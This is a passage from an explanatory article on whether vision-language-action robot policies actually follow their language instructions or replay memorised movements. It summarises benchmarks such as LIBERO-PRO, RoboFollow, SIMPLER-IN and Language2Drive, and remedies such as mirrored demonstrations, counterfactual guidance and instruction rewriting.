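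One method was a classical control stack, a program that finds the objects in the image, builds a three-dimensional model of the scene and plans a path. Astra wrote this program, which took one engineer a couple of evenings. It succeeded in 60% of the scenes in the simpler test and 30% in the harder one. When Astra controlled the robot directly from the camera images, it succeeded in 90% of the scenes in the harder test.

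These last two figures correspond to 6 and 18 successes in 20 scenes. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few scenes, the true success rates could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 15% to 52% for the program and 70% to 97% for direct control. The results also come from one laboratory and one robot. Every method used Astra or a smaller model called Jev, so the results don't show how Astra compares with a VLA on the same scenes.

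Toropov says that the program was good at identifying the right object and that most of its errors came from cases nobody had planned for, so its failures had little to do with words. It failed almost every time on objects with unusual shapes, such as clamps. Direct control probably did better because Astra could adapt the movement to each object instead of depending on rules written in advance.

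Toloka also had Astra choose among predefined movements based on text descriptions, which is closer to SayCan. Astra succeeded in only 5 of the 20 scenes in the simpler test, and Jev succeeded in none. Each scene had one object and one container, so the command was hard to misinterpret. The failures more likely came from the limited choice of movements or from details missing from the text descriptions.

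Direct control was expensive and slow. Each attempt cost about $5, so one pass through the 20 scenes would cost about $100. Toropov had to adjust the setup to allow for Astra's delays, and Williams reports that the model has to pause for seconds between movements.

Under direct control, Astra connects words to movement itself, as a VLA does, but its ability to do so must come mostly from its general training. Toloka was trying to avoid the cost of collecting demonstrations and training a VLA on them. Williams links Astra's skill with robots to a jump in spatial reasoning, which also shows in the three-dimensional computer models of houses and circuit boards it can build. Building these models and directing a gripper both require specifying positions as numbers. Astra also has to produce less than π0.5, because it can specify where the gripper should go and let the controller run the motors.

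Researchers disagree about whether models like Astra will replace VLAs. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that a single large model could become good at both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on a robot, which would still need a smaller model in case the internet connection failed. RT-2 had the same problems, and later VLAs became faster with smaller networks and action chunks. Chunks alone would not fix Astra's slow reactions, because an arm that moved for several seconds based on one image would not respond if the cup slipped.

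## Do robots act on the words or repeat movements they were shown?

A VLA learns movements from demonstrations, and within one set of demonstrations the same instruction usually goes with much the same movement. If a robot puts a bowl on a plate when told to, it may have acted on the words, or it may have repeated what people always did in that scene. Researchers try to tell which by changing the words or the scene and checking whether the movement changes as it should.

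Many of these tests use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. Four of its groups, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, have ten tasks each, and policies trained further on these tasks often succeed more than 90% of the time. However, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects' starting positions differ by amounts too small to notice. A policy could therefore score well by repeating the movements it was shown.

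### When the scene gives the task away

Zhou and colleagues took a policy that could carry out the instruction "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" and replaced the instruction with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and "xxx". The arm made nearly the same movement and still reached for the salad dressing. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle and put nothing in its place, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood.

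Zhou and colleagues also published success rates for reworded instructions and new tasks, but Chen and colleagues found a fault in the released code for those two tests. The policy received the original instruction, while the simulator scored it on the new one. The maintainers have acknowledged the fault, which doesn't affect the tests that move objects and keep the instruction. Other researchers have since measured how policies perform without words.

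Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a VLA on simulated household tasks without giving it any instructions. It succeeded in 44.6% of test runs, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions. They then did the same with LIBERO:

| LIBERO group | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
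| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

All ten tasks in the Goal group start from the same scene, so a policy that can't use the instruction would pick the right task about one time in ten. In the other groups, the scene usually shows which task it is.

Lian and colleagues explain this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If *s* is the scene, *w* the instruction and *a* the movement, then *H*(*w* | *s*) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. It limits how much the words and the movement can have in common beyond what the scene already gives away:

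*I*(*w*; *a* | *s*) = *H*(*w* | *s*) − *H*(*w* | *a*, *s*) ≤ *H*(*w* | *s*)

If each scene appears with only one instruction, the entropy of the instruction given the scene, *H*(*w* | *s*), is zero, and a policy can learn every demonstrated movement without using the words. If ten equally common instructions share a scene, the entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the policy needs the words to select the right movement.

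A policy might still use words it doesn't need. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Vision Overrides Language* by taking instructions away at test time from policies trained with them. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5 and from 94.2% to 18.5% for the earlier π0. So these policies relied on the words to very different degrees, although an empty instruction might also disrupt a policy simply because it is unfamiliar.

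Fang and colleagues then built LIBERO-CF, which pairs LIBERO's familiar scenes with new but feasible instructions. For example, the robot might have to pick up an object that had only been in the background during training. π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of runs and completed the new task in 13.2%. In 60.9% of runs, it completed the task it had been trained to do in that scene. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of runs and the trained one in 78.6%.

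In many of these failures, π0.5 evidently could have carried out the new instruction if the familiar object hadn't been there. When Fang and colleagues removed the object that the old task required in one group of tests, the policy's success with the new instructions rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, though a less cluttered scene may have helped a little.

*LA4VLA* (2026) reports a related weakness in a policy that received pairs of opposite instructions. With the matching image, the policy moved in clearly different directions for the two instructions. When the researchers removed the image or replaced it with another from the same scene, the two movements became hard to tell apart.

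### When one word changes the outcome

The wording of an instruction can affect whether a robot carries it out, so the scene alone doesn't determine what the robot does. Watts and Cui (2026) found in *Rephrase Before You Act* that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". In another comparison, "fire up the stove" worked every time and "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time.

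A version of π0 trained on several wordings of each task, to make it less sensitive to phrasing, showed similar effects. It succeeded 69% of the time with "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" and 8% of the time without the word "purple". Writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised its success rate by 44 percentage points, even though the two mean the same thing.

Watts and Cui deliberately searched for such cases, so these examples are extreme. They ran π0.5 50 times with each phrase and compared 426 pairs of phrases. Chance alone would make about 21 of those pairs look significantly different, but it can't explain a drop from 100% to 2%. On tasks from π0.5's further training, 44% of the pairs differed significantly and by at least 18 percentage points. On other LIBERO tasks only 5% did, which is about what chance would produce.

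Deliberately convoluted wording produced the same pattern. Success fell from 97% to 47% on the tasks used in further training, but only from 52% to 48% on the others, a difference too small to measure reliably. Watts and Cui suggest that the policy responds to language only where it has been trained to.

A policy can also fail on a reworded instruction without losing the information about which task to do. A Chinese press report, 机器之心's *反击VLA中「L」无用论* (2026), describes experiments by a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a robotics company. A small policy called VLA-Adapter succeeded on 98.2% of LIBERO-Goal runs with the original instructions and 46.8% with reworded ones. In a smaller set of runs with reworded instructions, the researchers replaced the word vectors at one late point in the network with those from the original wording, and success rose from 60% to 96%. The new wording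 had shifted the vectors slightly, and this shift had caused the part of the network that produces movement to output a different action.

The same replacement at any single layer of π0.5 removed at most 31.3% of the difference between its movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) likewise found that π0.5's sensitivity to altered instructions is spread over its earliest layers and some later ones, while GR00T N1.7's is mainly in early layers.

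### A familiar movement, adjusted by sight

Chen and colleagues propose a mechanism that could explain why a policy can carry on as usual when given nonsense yet fail because of one ordinary word. The instruction selects one of the movements the policy saw in training, and vision adjusts this movement to the positions of the objects. They call this instruction-action binding. Such a policy responds to words and images, but it doesn't combine them to work out what the instruction requires in the scene in front of it.

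To test the account, they separated changes that leave the familiar movement correct from changes that make it wrong. Rewording an instruction or recolouring an object is a nuisance change, because the old movement will still do. A **counterfactual test** changes the scene or the instruction so that success requires a different movement. They corrected the fault in the LIBERO-PRO code and tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Averaging over the four groups of tasks gives:

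| Test | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 96% | 93% |
| Instruction reworded | 96% | 92% |
| Object's appearance changed | 87% | 77% |
| Objects' positions swapped | 27% | 1% |
| New task | 26% | 20% |

Rewording the instructions did little harm here, so most ordinary rewordings are much less likely to cause failure than "hot plate". On new tasks in the Object group, a hand-written program given every object's position succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, while π0.5 succeeded in 11%, so the low scores in the last two rows do not show that the tasks were impossible.

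Chen and colleagues then examined what π0.5 did when it failed. They set up 381 runs with altered scenes or instructions, and a person compared each run with the original task, the new task and the other tasks from training. In 69% of runs the robot followed familiar behaviour. It repeated the original task in 52% of all runs, carried out a different task from training in 15%, and combined pieces of several in about 1%. In 27% it did what the change required, or nearly so. In the remaining 4% its movement was incoherent. A second person labelled 117 of the runs and agreed 91% of the time on whether the robot was following familiar behaviour.

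These percentages depend on which changes the researchers chose. In some runs they only shifted the target by 10 cm, and π0.5 usually followed it. Excluding the kinds of change where the familiar movement could still be right, the share of familiar behaviour rises to 87% of 291 runs. GR00T N1.7 showed familiar behaviour in 73% of all 381 runs, was correct or nearly so in 14%, and collapsed in 13%.

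The best evidence that the words affect what the robot does comes from the runs in which it switched to a different task from its training. In the Goal group, where every task shares a scene, Chen and colleagues changed several parts of an instruction at once. The robot then carried out another task it had been trained on in 21 of 30 runs. If it had ignored the words, changing them would not have made it switch tasks.

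In nine other runs, the researchers kept the instruction the same but swapped the named object with another one, then moved that other object by 10 cm. Every time, the robot picked up the wrong object, which was now near the named object's usual place. But it reached to that object's shifted position, so it was using vision to guide its movement rather than replaying a fixed path.

### Inside the network

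The replacement experiment described earlier supports this account. Substituting another task's vectors redirected π0.5's arm in 109 of 200 runs, compared with 0 of 200 normal runs. The robot never completed its own task with the substituted vectors, but completed it in all 200 normal runs. Of the 50 pairs of tasks, the substitution redirected the arm in all four runs for 25 pairs and in none for 21.

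Because those vectors also carried information about the image, Chen and colleagues used recordings from a real arm to separate the effects of words and images. They redirected the predicted movement in about three quarters of 48 cases by replacing only the part that came from the instruction, and in about one fifth by replacing only the part that came from the images.

They also looked at 45 runs in which an altered instruction had led π0.5 to carry out the wrong familiar task. For each run, they compared the vectors for the altered instruction with those for all ten training instructions, using the same image. In 34 of the 45 runs, the closest match was the instruction for the task the robot carried out. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22 runs. The network therefore seems to treat some instructions as similar for reasons beyond shared words.

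Watts and Cui say the cause of the sensitivity is still unknown. One possible explanation for the "hot plate" failure is that LIBERO has instructions about plates, so the phrase may lead the network to a plate instead of to the stove, but they did not test this.

Chen and colleagues' evidence is strongest for the Goal group. Where each scene has its own task, a robot can also use the scene to select its movement, which would explain why nonsense instructions made so little difference. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that robots often do this. Robots may treat both the instruction and the scene as cues to a familiar task, and follow the stronger cue when the two conflict.

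### Why the demonstrations allow it

Chen and colleagues compare two idealised policies. A grounded policy works out what the words refer to, finds it in the scene and moves accordingly:

π(*a* | *s*, *w*) = π(*a* | *g*(*s*, *r*(*w*)))

Here *r*(*w*) is what the words refer to, and *g* finds it in the scene *s*. This sense of "grounded" is weaker than Harnad's because it concerns only how the movement depends on the words and the scene, not whether the words mean anything to the policy.

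The other policy is a lookup, which selects a movement by comparing the instruction with those from training:

π(*a* | *s*, *w*) = π(*a* | *k*(*w*))

*k*(*w*) = the *j* that minimises *d*(*f*(*w*), *f*(*w*ⱼ))

The function *f* turns an instruction into a vector, *d* measures the distance between two vectors, and *w*ⱼ is the *j*th instruction from training. The policy finds the training instruction nearest to the given one and makes the movement that went with it.

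Suppose that in every demonstration of "pick up the cup", the cup stands about 20 cm to the left of the arm, give or take 1 cm, and that in every demonstration of "pick up the bowl", the bowl stands about 20 cm to the right. For the cup, a lookup that always reaches 20 cm to the left has an average squared error of about 1 cm². If it also uses the camera to correct the last centimetre, its error falls to zero, the same as a grounded policy's, so training does not favour either one. But if someone swaps the cup and the bowl, then asks the robot to pick up the cup, the grounded policy reaches to the right and picks up the cup, while the lookup reaches to the left and picks up the bowl.

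The same holds for flow matching. If the nearest familiar instruction almost determines the demonstrated movement *a*, it also almost determines the average velocity that the network learns to predict:

E[*a* − *a*₀ | *a*ₜ, *t*, *s*, *w*] ≈ E[*a* − *a*₀ | *a*ₜ, *t*, *k*(*w*)]

As before, *a*₀ is the noise and *a*ₜ is a mixture of that noise and the movement. The network can therefore reach a low training error without learning how the scene should affect the movement it produces.

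More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because a robot that repeats the movements it was shown would learn to repeat those too. Chen and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on a quarter, half and all of the LIBERO demonstrations. In every group, success with swapped positions or new tasks stayed at least 34 points below success on the unchanged tasks.

### One instruction, different movements

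Now suppose that half of the demonstrations of "pick up the cup" have the cup on the left and half have it on the right. A lookup trained by flow matching would go left and right about equally often, wherever the cup was, and its training error would stay high. The policy can do better only by using the cup's position.

Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a training method. For LIBERO, they mirrored the scene of each demonstration, mirrored the path of the gripper to match, replayed the result in the simulator and kept it if the robot still completed the task. They then trained the policy on matching pairs, minimising the sum

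*L*(*s*, *w*, *a*) + *L*(*s*′, *w*, *a*′)

where *L* is the usual imitation error. The words *w* are the same in both terms, but the scene and the correct movement differ.

This training raised average success with swapped positions from 36% to 59%. Most of the gain came from the new demonstrations, which raised success to 56% without the pairing. Success on new tasks rose only from 21% to 28%.

The effect was larger on a real arm, a UR5e that had to put one of four objects in a box. Each version of the policy learned from 400 demonstrations. One version got 100 per object, all in the same layout, and the others got 25 per object in each of four layouts. When the objects and the box were in positions not used in training, the single-layout policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials, the four-layout policy in 30, and the four-layout policy with paired training in 35. All three did well in the original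 layout, so a test there would not have shown the difference.

Some datasets already contain suitable pairs. CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, has demonstrations of the same instructions in rooms with different arrangements of drawers and switches. Pairing these demonstrations, without adding new ones, raised the share of runs in which π0.5 completed five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%.

Changing the scenes can make the policy worse. When Chen and colleagues mirrored the scenes in the Object group from front to back, success on the unchanged tasks fell from 94% to 24%. They think this happened because the main objects ended up in similar parts of the camera image, so the policy had to learn different movements for scenes that looked nearly the same and could no longer pick the right one. Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the objects after mirroring, avoided this problem.

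The retrained policy also learned only the distinctions that the new demonstrations required. When an instruction in the Spatial group named a new destination, the ordinary policy still completed the original placement in 29 of 30 runs, and the retrained one did so in 3. But when the instruction named a new object, both versions still picked up the bowl. Every training instruction in that group mentions the same black bowl, so the policy could learn the tasks without using the word "bowl".

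### Making the words count for more

Fang and colleagues leave the policy as it is and change how it computes a movement. Their method, counterfactual action guidance, runs the policy once with the instruction and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

*a* = *a*₀ + ω(*a*₁ − *a*₀)

In this formula, *a*₀ is the movement without the words, *a*₁ the movement with them, and ω the strength of the guidance. Suppose a familiar object stands 10 cm to the left and the named object 10 cm to the right. The policy aims 10 cm to the left without the words and 2 cm to the left with them. If ω is 1.5, the result is −10 + 1.5 × 8 = 2, or 2 cm to the right, so the arm starts moving right. As it approaches the named object, new images may strengthen that choice.

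On LIBERO-CF, this method raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separate policy, trained without any words, supplied the movement *a*₀. On a real arm, success rose by 17.2 percentage points on average. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%. The method can't supply a skill that the policy lacks. Setting ω too high makes the movements inaccurate, because the formula can produce movements that neither run would have made. The method also increases the time to compute each chunk from 80 to about 130 milliseconds.

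LangForce, the method that Lian and colleagues propose, changes the training instead. It adds 64 tokens to the vision-language model and passes only the vectors of these tokens to the part that produces movement. In one pass the tokens come before the instruction, so they can draw only on the image. In another they come after it and can draw on both. The training aims to increase

log [π(*a* | *s*, *w*) / *p*(*a* | *s*)] = log *p*(*w* | *a*, *s*) − log *p*(*w* | *s*)

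This quantity is large when the movement makes the instruction easier to guess than it would be from the scene alone. The robot uses only the pass that includes the instruction, so it doesn't run more slowly.

LangForce raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% on one simulated benchmark and from 47.8% to 52.6% on the household tasks. On a real arm picking up vegetables, it succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the same model without the method. Better grasping would also raise success rates, so it may account for part of the gain.

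The inequality that Lian and colleagues use to explain the problem also limits their solution. Averaged over the training data, the quantity above is the information *I*(*w*; *a* | *s*), which cannot exceed *H*(*w* | *s*). If each scene is paired with only one instruction, the data contain no such information for any method to recover. Lian and colleagues accept that collecting ambiguous scenes is the more fundamental remedy but note that replacing existing data is expensive.

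### Changing the instruction instead of the robot

Watts and Cui address this problem by rewording the instructions. They collected 5,453 instructions with scores for how well π0 handled each one, and had a language model summarise the evidence in 10 to 20 rules. One rule is to keep the word "plate" and never replace it with "dish". When a person gives a command, another language model rewrites it once according to the rules, before the robot starts to move.

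On 12 simulated tasks not used to make the rules, the rewriting raised π0's success rate from about 25% by roughly four to seven percentage points, a relative gain of 16 to 27%. With rules made for π0.5, success rose from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks from its further training but didn't change on other tasks. Changing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" to "stove" raised success by 45 percentage points on the few instructions that used those words.

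Rewriting an instruction helps the robot select the right familiar movement, but not when the scene requires a movement that no familiar instruction would select. In terms of Harnad's problem, the language model connects the user's words to the words that work best with the robot, but it doesn't improve the policy's connection between those words and movement.

The Shanghai team did something similar inside the network. According to 机器之心, they had a separate text-only network encode the instruction, fed the result into the policy, and retrained the part that produces movement. VLA-Adapter's success rate on reworded instructions rose from 46.8% to 70.9%, without any reworded instructions in training. π0.5 gained much less, rising from 73.6% to 75.6%, because its pretraining on large and varied data had already made it better at handling rewording.

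### Misunderstanding or clumsiness?

*RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives robots separate scores for intent and execution. The intent score measures whether the robot attempts the right thing at each stage of a task, such as reaching for the correct object. The execution score measures whether it completes that stage. This helps distinguish a robot that drops the right cup from one that misunderstands the command and lifts the wrong cup.

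In Guo and colleagues' benchmark, a robot also needs the words to know which task to do. The benchmark has 75 training tasks but only six starting arrangements, so the average uncertainty about the task after seeing the scene is 3.78 bits. For the four LIBERO groups it is 0.88 bits, nearly all of it from the Goal group. When they gave π0.5 empty instructions, its average intent score fell from 55.7% to 12.3%.

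The tests have four levels. Averaging π0.5's scores over the four kinds of scene gives:

| Level | Intent | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes and instructions | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| Objects swapped, same instruction | 56.0% | 52.8% |
| Same scene, familiar words in new combinations | 38.5% | 35.7% |
| Both changed | 36.1% | 33.4% |

π0.5's execution score is two or three percentage points below its intent score at every level. It usually carried out what it attempted, but it often attempted the wrong thing. An earlier version of GR00T, N1.6, had a larger gap in familiar scenes that tested object properties such as colour and size. It scored 70.9% on intent and 51.2% on execution, so it often chose correctly but failed to finish.

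Failures of intent can come from the vision-language model or from the step between that model and the movement. Guo and colleagues asked 20 questions about the objects in one kind of scene. π0.5's own language model answered 3 correctly after further training, while a stronger one, Qwen3-VL, answered 19. But a policy they built on Qwen3-VL had an intent score of 67.9% in familiar situations and 6.3% when objects were swapped. A policy can therefore choose a movement without using the correct information its language model has about the scene.

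Guo and colleagues also tried two of the remedies on that kind of scene. Guidance made π0.5 worse even in familiar situations, where its intent score fell from 93.6% to 43.6% with ω at 1.5. They think this happened because many tasks fit each scene, so the policy can only guess when run without words, and exaggerating the difference from a guess adds noise. In LIBERO's scenes, the run without words reliably produces the one familiar task, so guidance has a consistent behaviour to steer away from. LangForce did no better than the ordinary Qwen3-VL policy at familiar combinations and worse at new ones, where it scored 18.6% compared with 31.1%.

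Other changes helped a little. Training π0.5 on five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised its intent score from 41.5% to 53.0% in tests where both the scene and the instruction were new. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised every score, but the gap between familiar and new instructions stayed about the same. Guo and colleagues did not test training on more varied layouts, which had helped most in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

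### From small benchmarks to larger models

Nearly all of these policies had further training on a small set of tasks. The four LIBERO groups contain 40 tasks with 50 demonstrations each, and *RoboFollow* has 3,750 demonstrations. Such training pairs each instruction with a narrow range of movements, so a lookup can fit the data. The results can't show whether a large model would behave the same way before that training, or after training on much more varied data.

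There are reasons to think π0.5 would do better. Its original training included recordings from about 100 homes, where "pick up the plate" must have gone with many different movements. By Chen and colleagues' reasoning, a model that looked up one stored movement for each command would fit such data poorly. After Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 further on a real arm, it picked up a cube in 5 of 10 trials and a basketball in 6 of 10, though neither object appeared in the new demonstrations. In four of its five failures with the cube, it carried out the task from those demonstrations instead. The further training thus seems to have obscured an ability the model already had.

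In Toloka's harder test, GPT-6 Astra had no demonstrations to repeat, yet it succeeded in 18 of 20 scenes. Choosing the object and the container at random would be right one time in six. This is only one small test, and it did not include the swaps and altered instructions on which the VLAs failed.

Even in a large dataset, each scene will reveal the task if people only ever ask the robot to do the obvious thing there. Lian and colleagues trained a policy without instructions on two large collections of real demonstrations. Its training error was 0.13, compared with 0.08 for a policy trained with instructions. They consider these figures close, but the first is about 60% higher, so the instructions did add some information. In a simulator that looked different from the training scenes, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded.

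Guo and colleagues note that π0.7, with more diverse data and more detailed instructions, reportedly follows instructions better than earlier models, but they did not test it. Chen and colleagues also did not test general-purpose use without further training.

Results from small benchmarks may still apply to many robots in use, because developers commonly train a large model further on their own task. The UR5e policy that succeeded in 3 of 40 trials also started from the pretrained π0.5. After further training on 400 demonstrations in a single layout, it worked in that layout and almost nowhere else.

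## Can a robot be told how to move as well as what to do?

The tests so far mostly checked whether a robot chose the right task and object, but a person may also care about how the robot moves. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls "put the carrot on the plate" a what-level instruction, because it specifies the task and the object, and "grasp the carrot by its green end" a how-level instruction, because it specifies how to carry the task out. How-level instructions can also concern the path, the speed, the force, or exactly where to put an object down.

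A single word can belong to both levels. "Shove the cup" names a task, but the verb also requires a hard and abrupt movement.

### The information in a how-level instruction

Park and colleagues express the value of a how-level instruction with the measure of information that Lian and colleagues applied to whole instructions. Let *s* be the scene, *w* the what-level instruction, *m* the how-level instruction and *a* an action that accomplishes the task. Then

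*I*(*a*; *m* | *s*, *w*) > 0

An accurate how-level instruction therefore reduces uncertainty about the right action, even for a robot that already has the scene and the task. Suppose an invisible barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and the near and far sides are equally likely to be open. The camera image leaves one bit of uncertainty about which side to approach from, and the instruction "approach from the far side" removes it. A policy that used this information should succeed more often with the instruction than without it, or at least no less often.

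The formula suits advice better than preferences. If the robot can get the carrot to the plate by lifting either end, "by the green end" only specifies which of two successful movements the speaker wants. A test that checks only where the carrot ended up can't detect whether the robot obeyed.

The limit that Lian and colleagues found for whole instructions applies here too. If every demonstration comes with only a what-level sentence, *m* is always blank, so *H*(*m* | *s*, *w*) is zero and a policy cannot learn from the demonstrations how words about manner should change a movement.

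### Correcting a robot after it fails

Park and colleagues tested five VLAs on four tasks, such as putting a spoon on a towel, with a simulated WidowX arm. Three were general models (π0, InternVLA-M1 and QwenGR00T), and two (InstructVLA and LangForce) were designed to follow instructions more closely. For each failed run, the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the video and a timeline of the arm's movements, and had it write a correction of one or two sentences. One correction was to move the arm further right, so that it lined up with the spoon's handle, before closing the gripper. The researchers checked 50 corrections by hand and found that 44 identified the real cause of the failure and that the arm could have carried out all 50.

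They then repeated each failed run from the same starting position in three ways. In one, they changed only the random seed, which determines the noise that the policy turns into a movement. In another, they kept the seed and added the correction to the instruction. In the third, they kept the seed and added a reversed correction, with "left" in place of "right", for example. The table gives the share of runs that then succeeded:

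| Models | Failed runs | New seed | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general models | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two instruction-following models | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The general models recovered more than twice as often when they tried again without advice as when they tried again with a correction, and they recovered about as often with the correction as with its opposite. The instruction-following models recovered twice as often with the correction as with its opposite, but the counts were small (20 runs and 10). The difference between the correction and its opposite was not statistically significant for any of the five models.

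Plain retries still did better when Park and colleagues gave the corrections with a new seed as well. Across all five models, 10.8% of runs succeeded with corrections, compared with 10.5% with reversed corrections and 20.9% with plain retries, so the new seed does not explain the difference. The extra length of the instruction does not explain it either, because 19.7% of runs succeeded with a neutral sentence asking the robot to follow the task as written. The how-level words evidently affected the movement mostly by disrupting it.

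The researchers also tried guidance during a run. A smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, monitored the arm and could add an instruction every eight steps. When it did so only after detecting a failure, the general models' average success rate barely changed, from 69.4% to 68.2%. When it added an instruction at every opportunity, their rate fell to 56.5%, and the instruction-following models' rate fell further, from 62.8% to 45.8%. Nobody checked these instructions and some may have been wrong, so this is weaker evidence than the results with corrections.

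### One sentence per demonstration

Park and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. In a typical demonstration, the arm approaches an object, grasps it, lifts it and carries it somewhere, while a single sentence describes the whole recording. Because the sentence stays the same as the movement changes, a policy can use it to identify the task and rely on the camera for everything else.

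Another possible explanation is that the policies' transformers give too little attention weight to the added words. The researchers compared the average attention per token in the correction with that in the task instruction. The ratio ranged from 0.41 for InstructVLA to 1.03 for LangForce, yet none of the models clearly benefited from the corrections. Attention weights do not show how words influence a movement, but this result makes the explanation less likely.

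To test their explanation, the researchers kept the recordings and changed only the text. They divided each demonstration into segments and had GPT-5.4 mini write a sentence describing the movement in each one, such as lowering the gripper over the spoon to the right height to grasp it. This produced 272,662 sentences for 43,771 demonstrations, or about six each. They trained all five models with these sentences added and control versions with the original instructions alone.

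They then compared the arm's path with a correction to its path with the reversed one. If the correction contains "right" and its reverse contains "left", the arm should end up further to the right with the correction. A policy that ignored the content would pass about half the time. The original models passed in 53.5% of cases, the controls in 52.7%, and the models trained on segment descriptions in 84.4%. In the median case, the two paths differed in the correct direction by 1.7 cm for the models trained on segment descriptions and by about 0.2 cm for the others.

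Moving in the instructed direction did not reliably turn a failure into a success. With a correction, the retrained models recovered from 12.1% of their failures, compared with 5.9% for the controls, but they recovered from 14.4% when they tried again without one. Only InternVLA-M1 did better with corrections than with retries, and chance could explain that difference. One possible reason is that "further right" doesn't specify how far, so an arm can move right and still miss the spoon. The clearest practical gain was that constant guidance lowered the retrained models' success by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 13.1 for the controls.

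Because the recordings were the same and the controls had the same training budget, the improvement in direction must come from the new text. Unlike the old text, it changed during the demonstration and described the movement. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these two effects, so a single sentence for the whole recording might work just as well if it mentioned the path. The experiment therefore supports the general point that robots need how-level text in their training, but leaves open whether the text has to change from segment to segment. It also covers only one kind of arm and short tasks.

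### When success depends on the instruction

Most tasks in the standard tests can succeed whether or not the robot follows the how-level instruction. Park and colleagues therefore built SIMPLER-IN, a set of three simulated tasks in which only the instruction contains the condition for success:

- **Path:** a transparent barrier, invisible to the cameras, blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction specifies the open side.
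- **Grasp:** the robot has to pick up a carrot by its green end or its orange end.
- **Place:** the robot has to put a spoon on the near half or the far half of a towel.

A hand-written program could solve all three tasks, but none of the models reliably followed the instructions. In every Path run where the carrot reached the plate, the gripper had passed over the barrier. In the other two tasks, about half of the successful runs matched the instruction, as expected if the instruction had no effect. The models trained on segment descriptions did no better, choosing the correct end of the carrot in 18 of 51 successful runs and the correct half of the towel in 20 of 45.

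This may be because about 84% of the training sentences mentioned a direction of motion, but very few mentioned a side to approach from, a part of an object, or its near or far half. The models seem to have learned to respond to words such as "left" and "down" rather than to follow instructions about movement in general. The invisible barrier is artificial, since real glass is usually partly visible, but a person might well want a robot to do what the other two tasks require.

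### Learning directions without images

Even simple direction words may depend on the image. The policy in *LA4VLA* that mixed up opposite instructions without the matching image had trained on short movements, with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target". Over 100 cases for each kind of image, its predicted movement went in the instructed direction this often:

| Image | Instructed direction |
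|---|---|
| Matching image | 98% |
| No image | 63% |
| Another image from the same scene | 66% |
| Image from a movement in the opposite direction | 35% |

When the image came from the opposite movement, the policy went against the instruction about two times out of three. The image and the instruction had always agreed in training, so the policy could use the image to determine whether to go up or down.

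To fix this, the researchers removed the images from part of the training. They had a vision-language model divide 9,560 demonstrations into short movements and describe each one, and people discarded the poor descriptions. This left 33,116 movements with instructions such as "lower the object downward toward the target". The policy learned to predict each movement from only the instruction and the robot's posture. It then moved in the instructed direction 99% of the time without an image, and 95% of the time when the researchers also substituted a posture from an opposite movement.

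The comparison between 99% and 63% is slightly unfair, because only the new policy had been trained without images. Tests on a real arm provide better evidence. The arm had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places on a shelf, or put a drink in one of nine squares. The starting scene didn't show which target was correct, so the robot needed the words. After the same final training on these tasks, a policy without the earlier training succeeded in 38% of 60 trials. One that had first learned the short movements with images succeeded in 48%, and one that had learned them without images succeeded in 82%.

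Both versions learned from the same short movements and descriptions, so the gain from 48% to 82% came from leaving out the images. This suggests that detailed text is not enough if the policy can predict the movement from the images. However, these tasks tested whether the arm reached the right target, not whether it followed a requested path.

### Manoeuvres, speed limits and timing on the road

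Passengers may also want to tell a car how to drive. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of opposite instructions, such as turning left or going straight on at a junction. Both instructions are feasible and start from the same scene, so a car that always turns left will succeed on only one. The main test has 64 pairs in a driving simulator, each in three wordings. The researchers first confirmed that the tasks were possible by completing both instructions in every pair with a controller that had access to the hidden targets.

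LMDrive, the best of the six main systems, carried out 12.2% of the instructions but never both instructions in a pair. Alpamayo 1.5 and SimLingo each carried out about 8% of the instructions, and each completed both instructions in 2 of 192 pairs. In 93.2% of the successful runs across the six systems, the system failed the other instruction in the pair.

This figure is less damning than it sounds, because when a system succeeds so rarely, most of its successes will lack a counterpart by chance. If each system's successes had fallen at random among the instructions, about 91% would have lacked a counterpart. LMDrive's results are better evidence of a fixed habit, because it carried out 14 instructions in all three wordings but never carried out the opposite of any of them.

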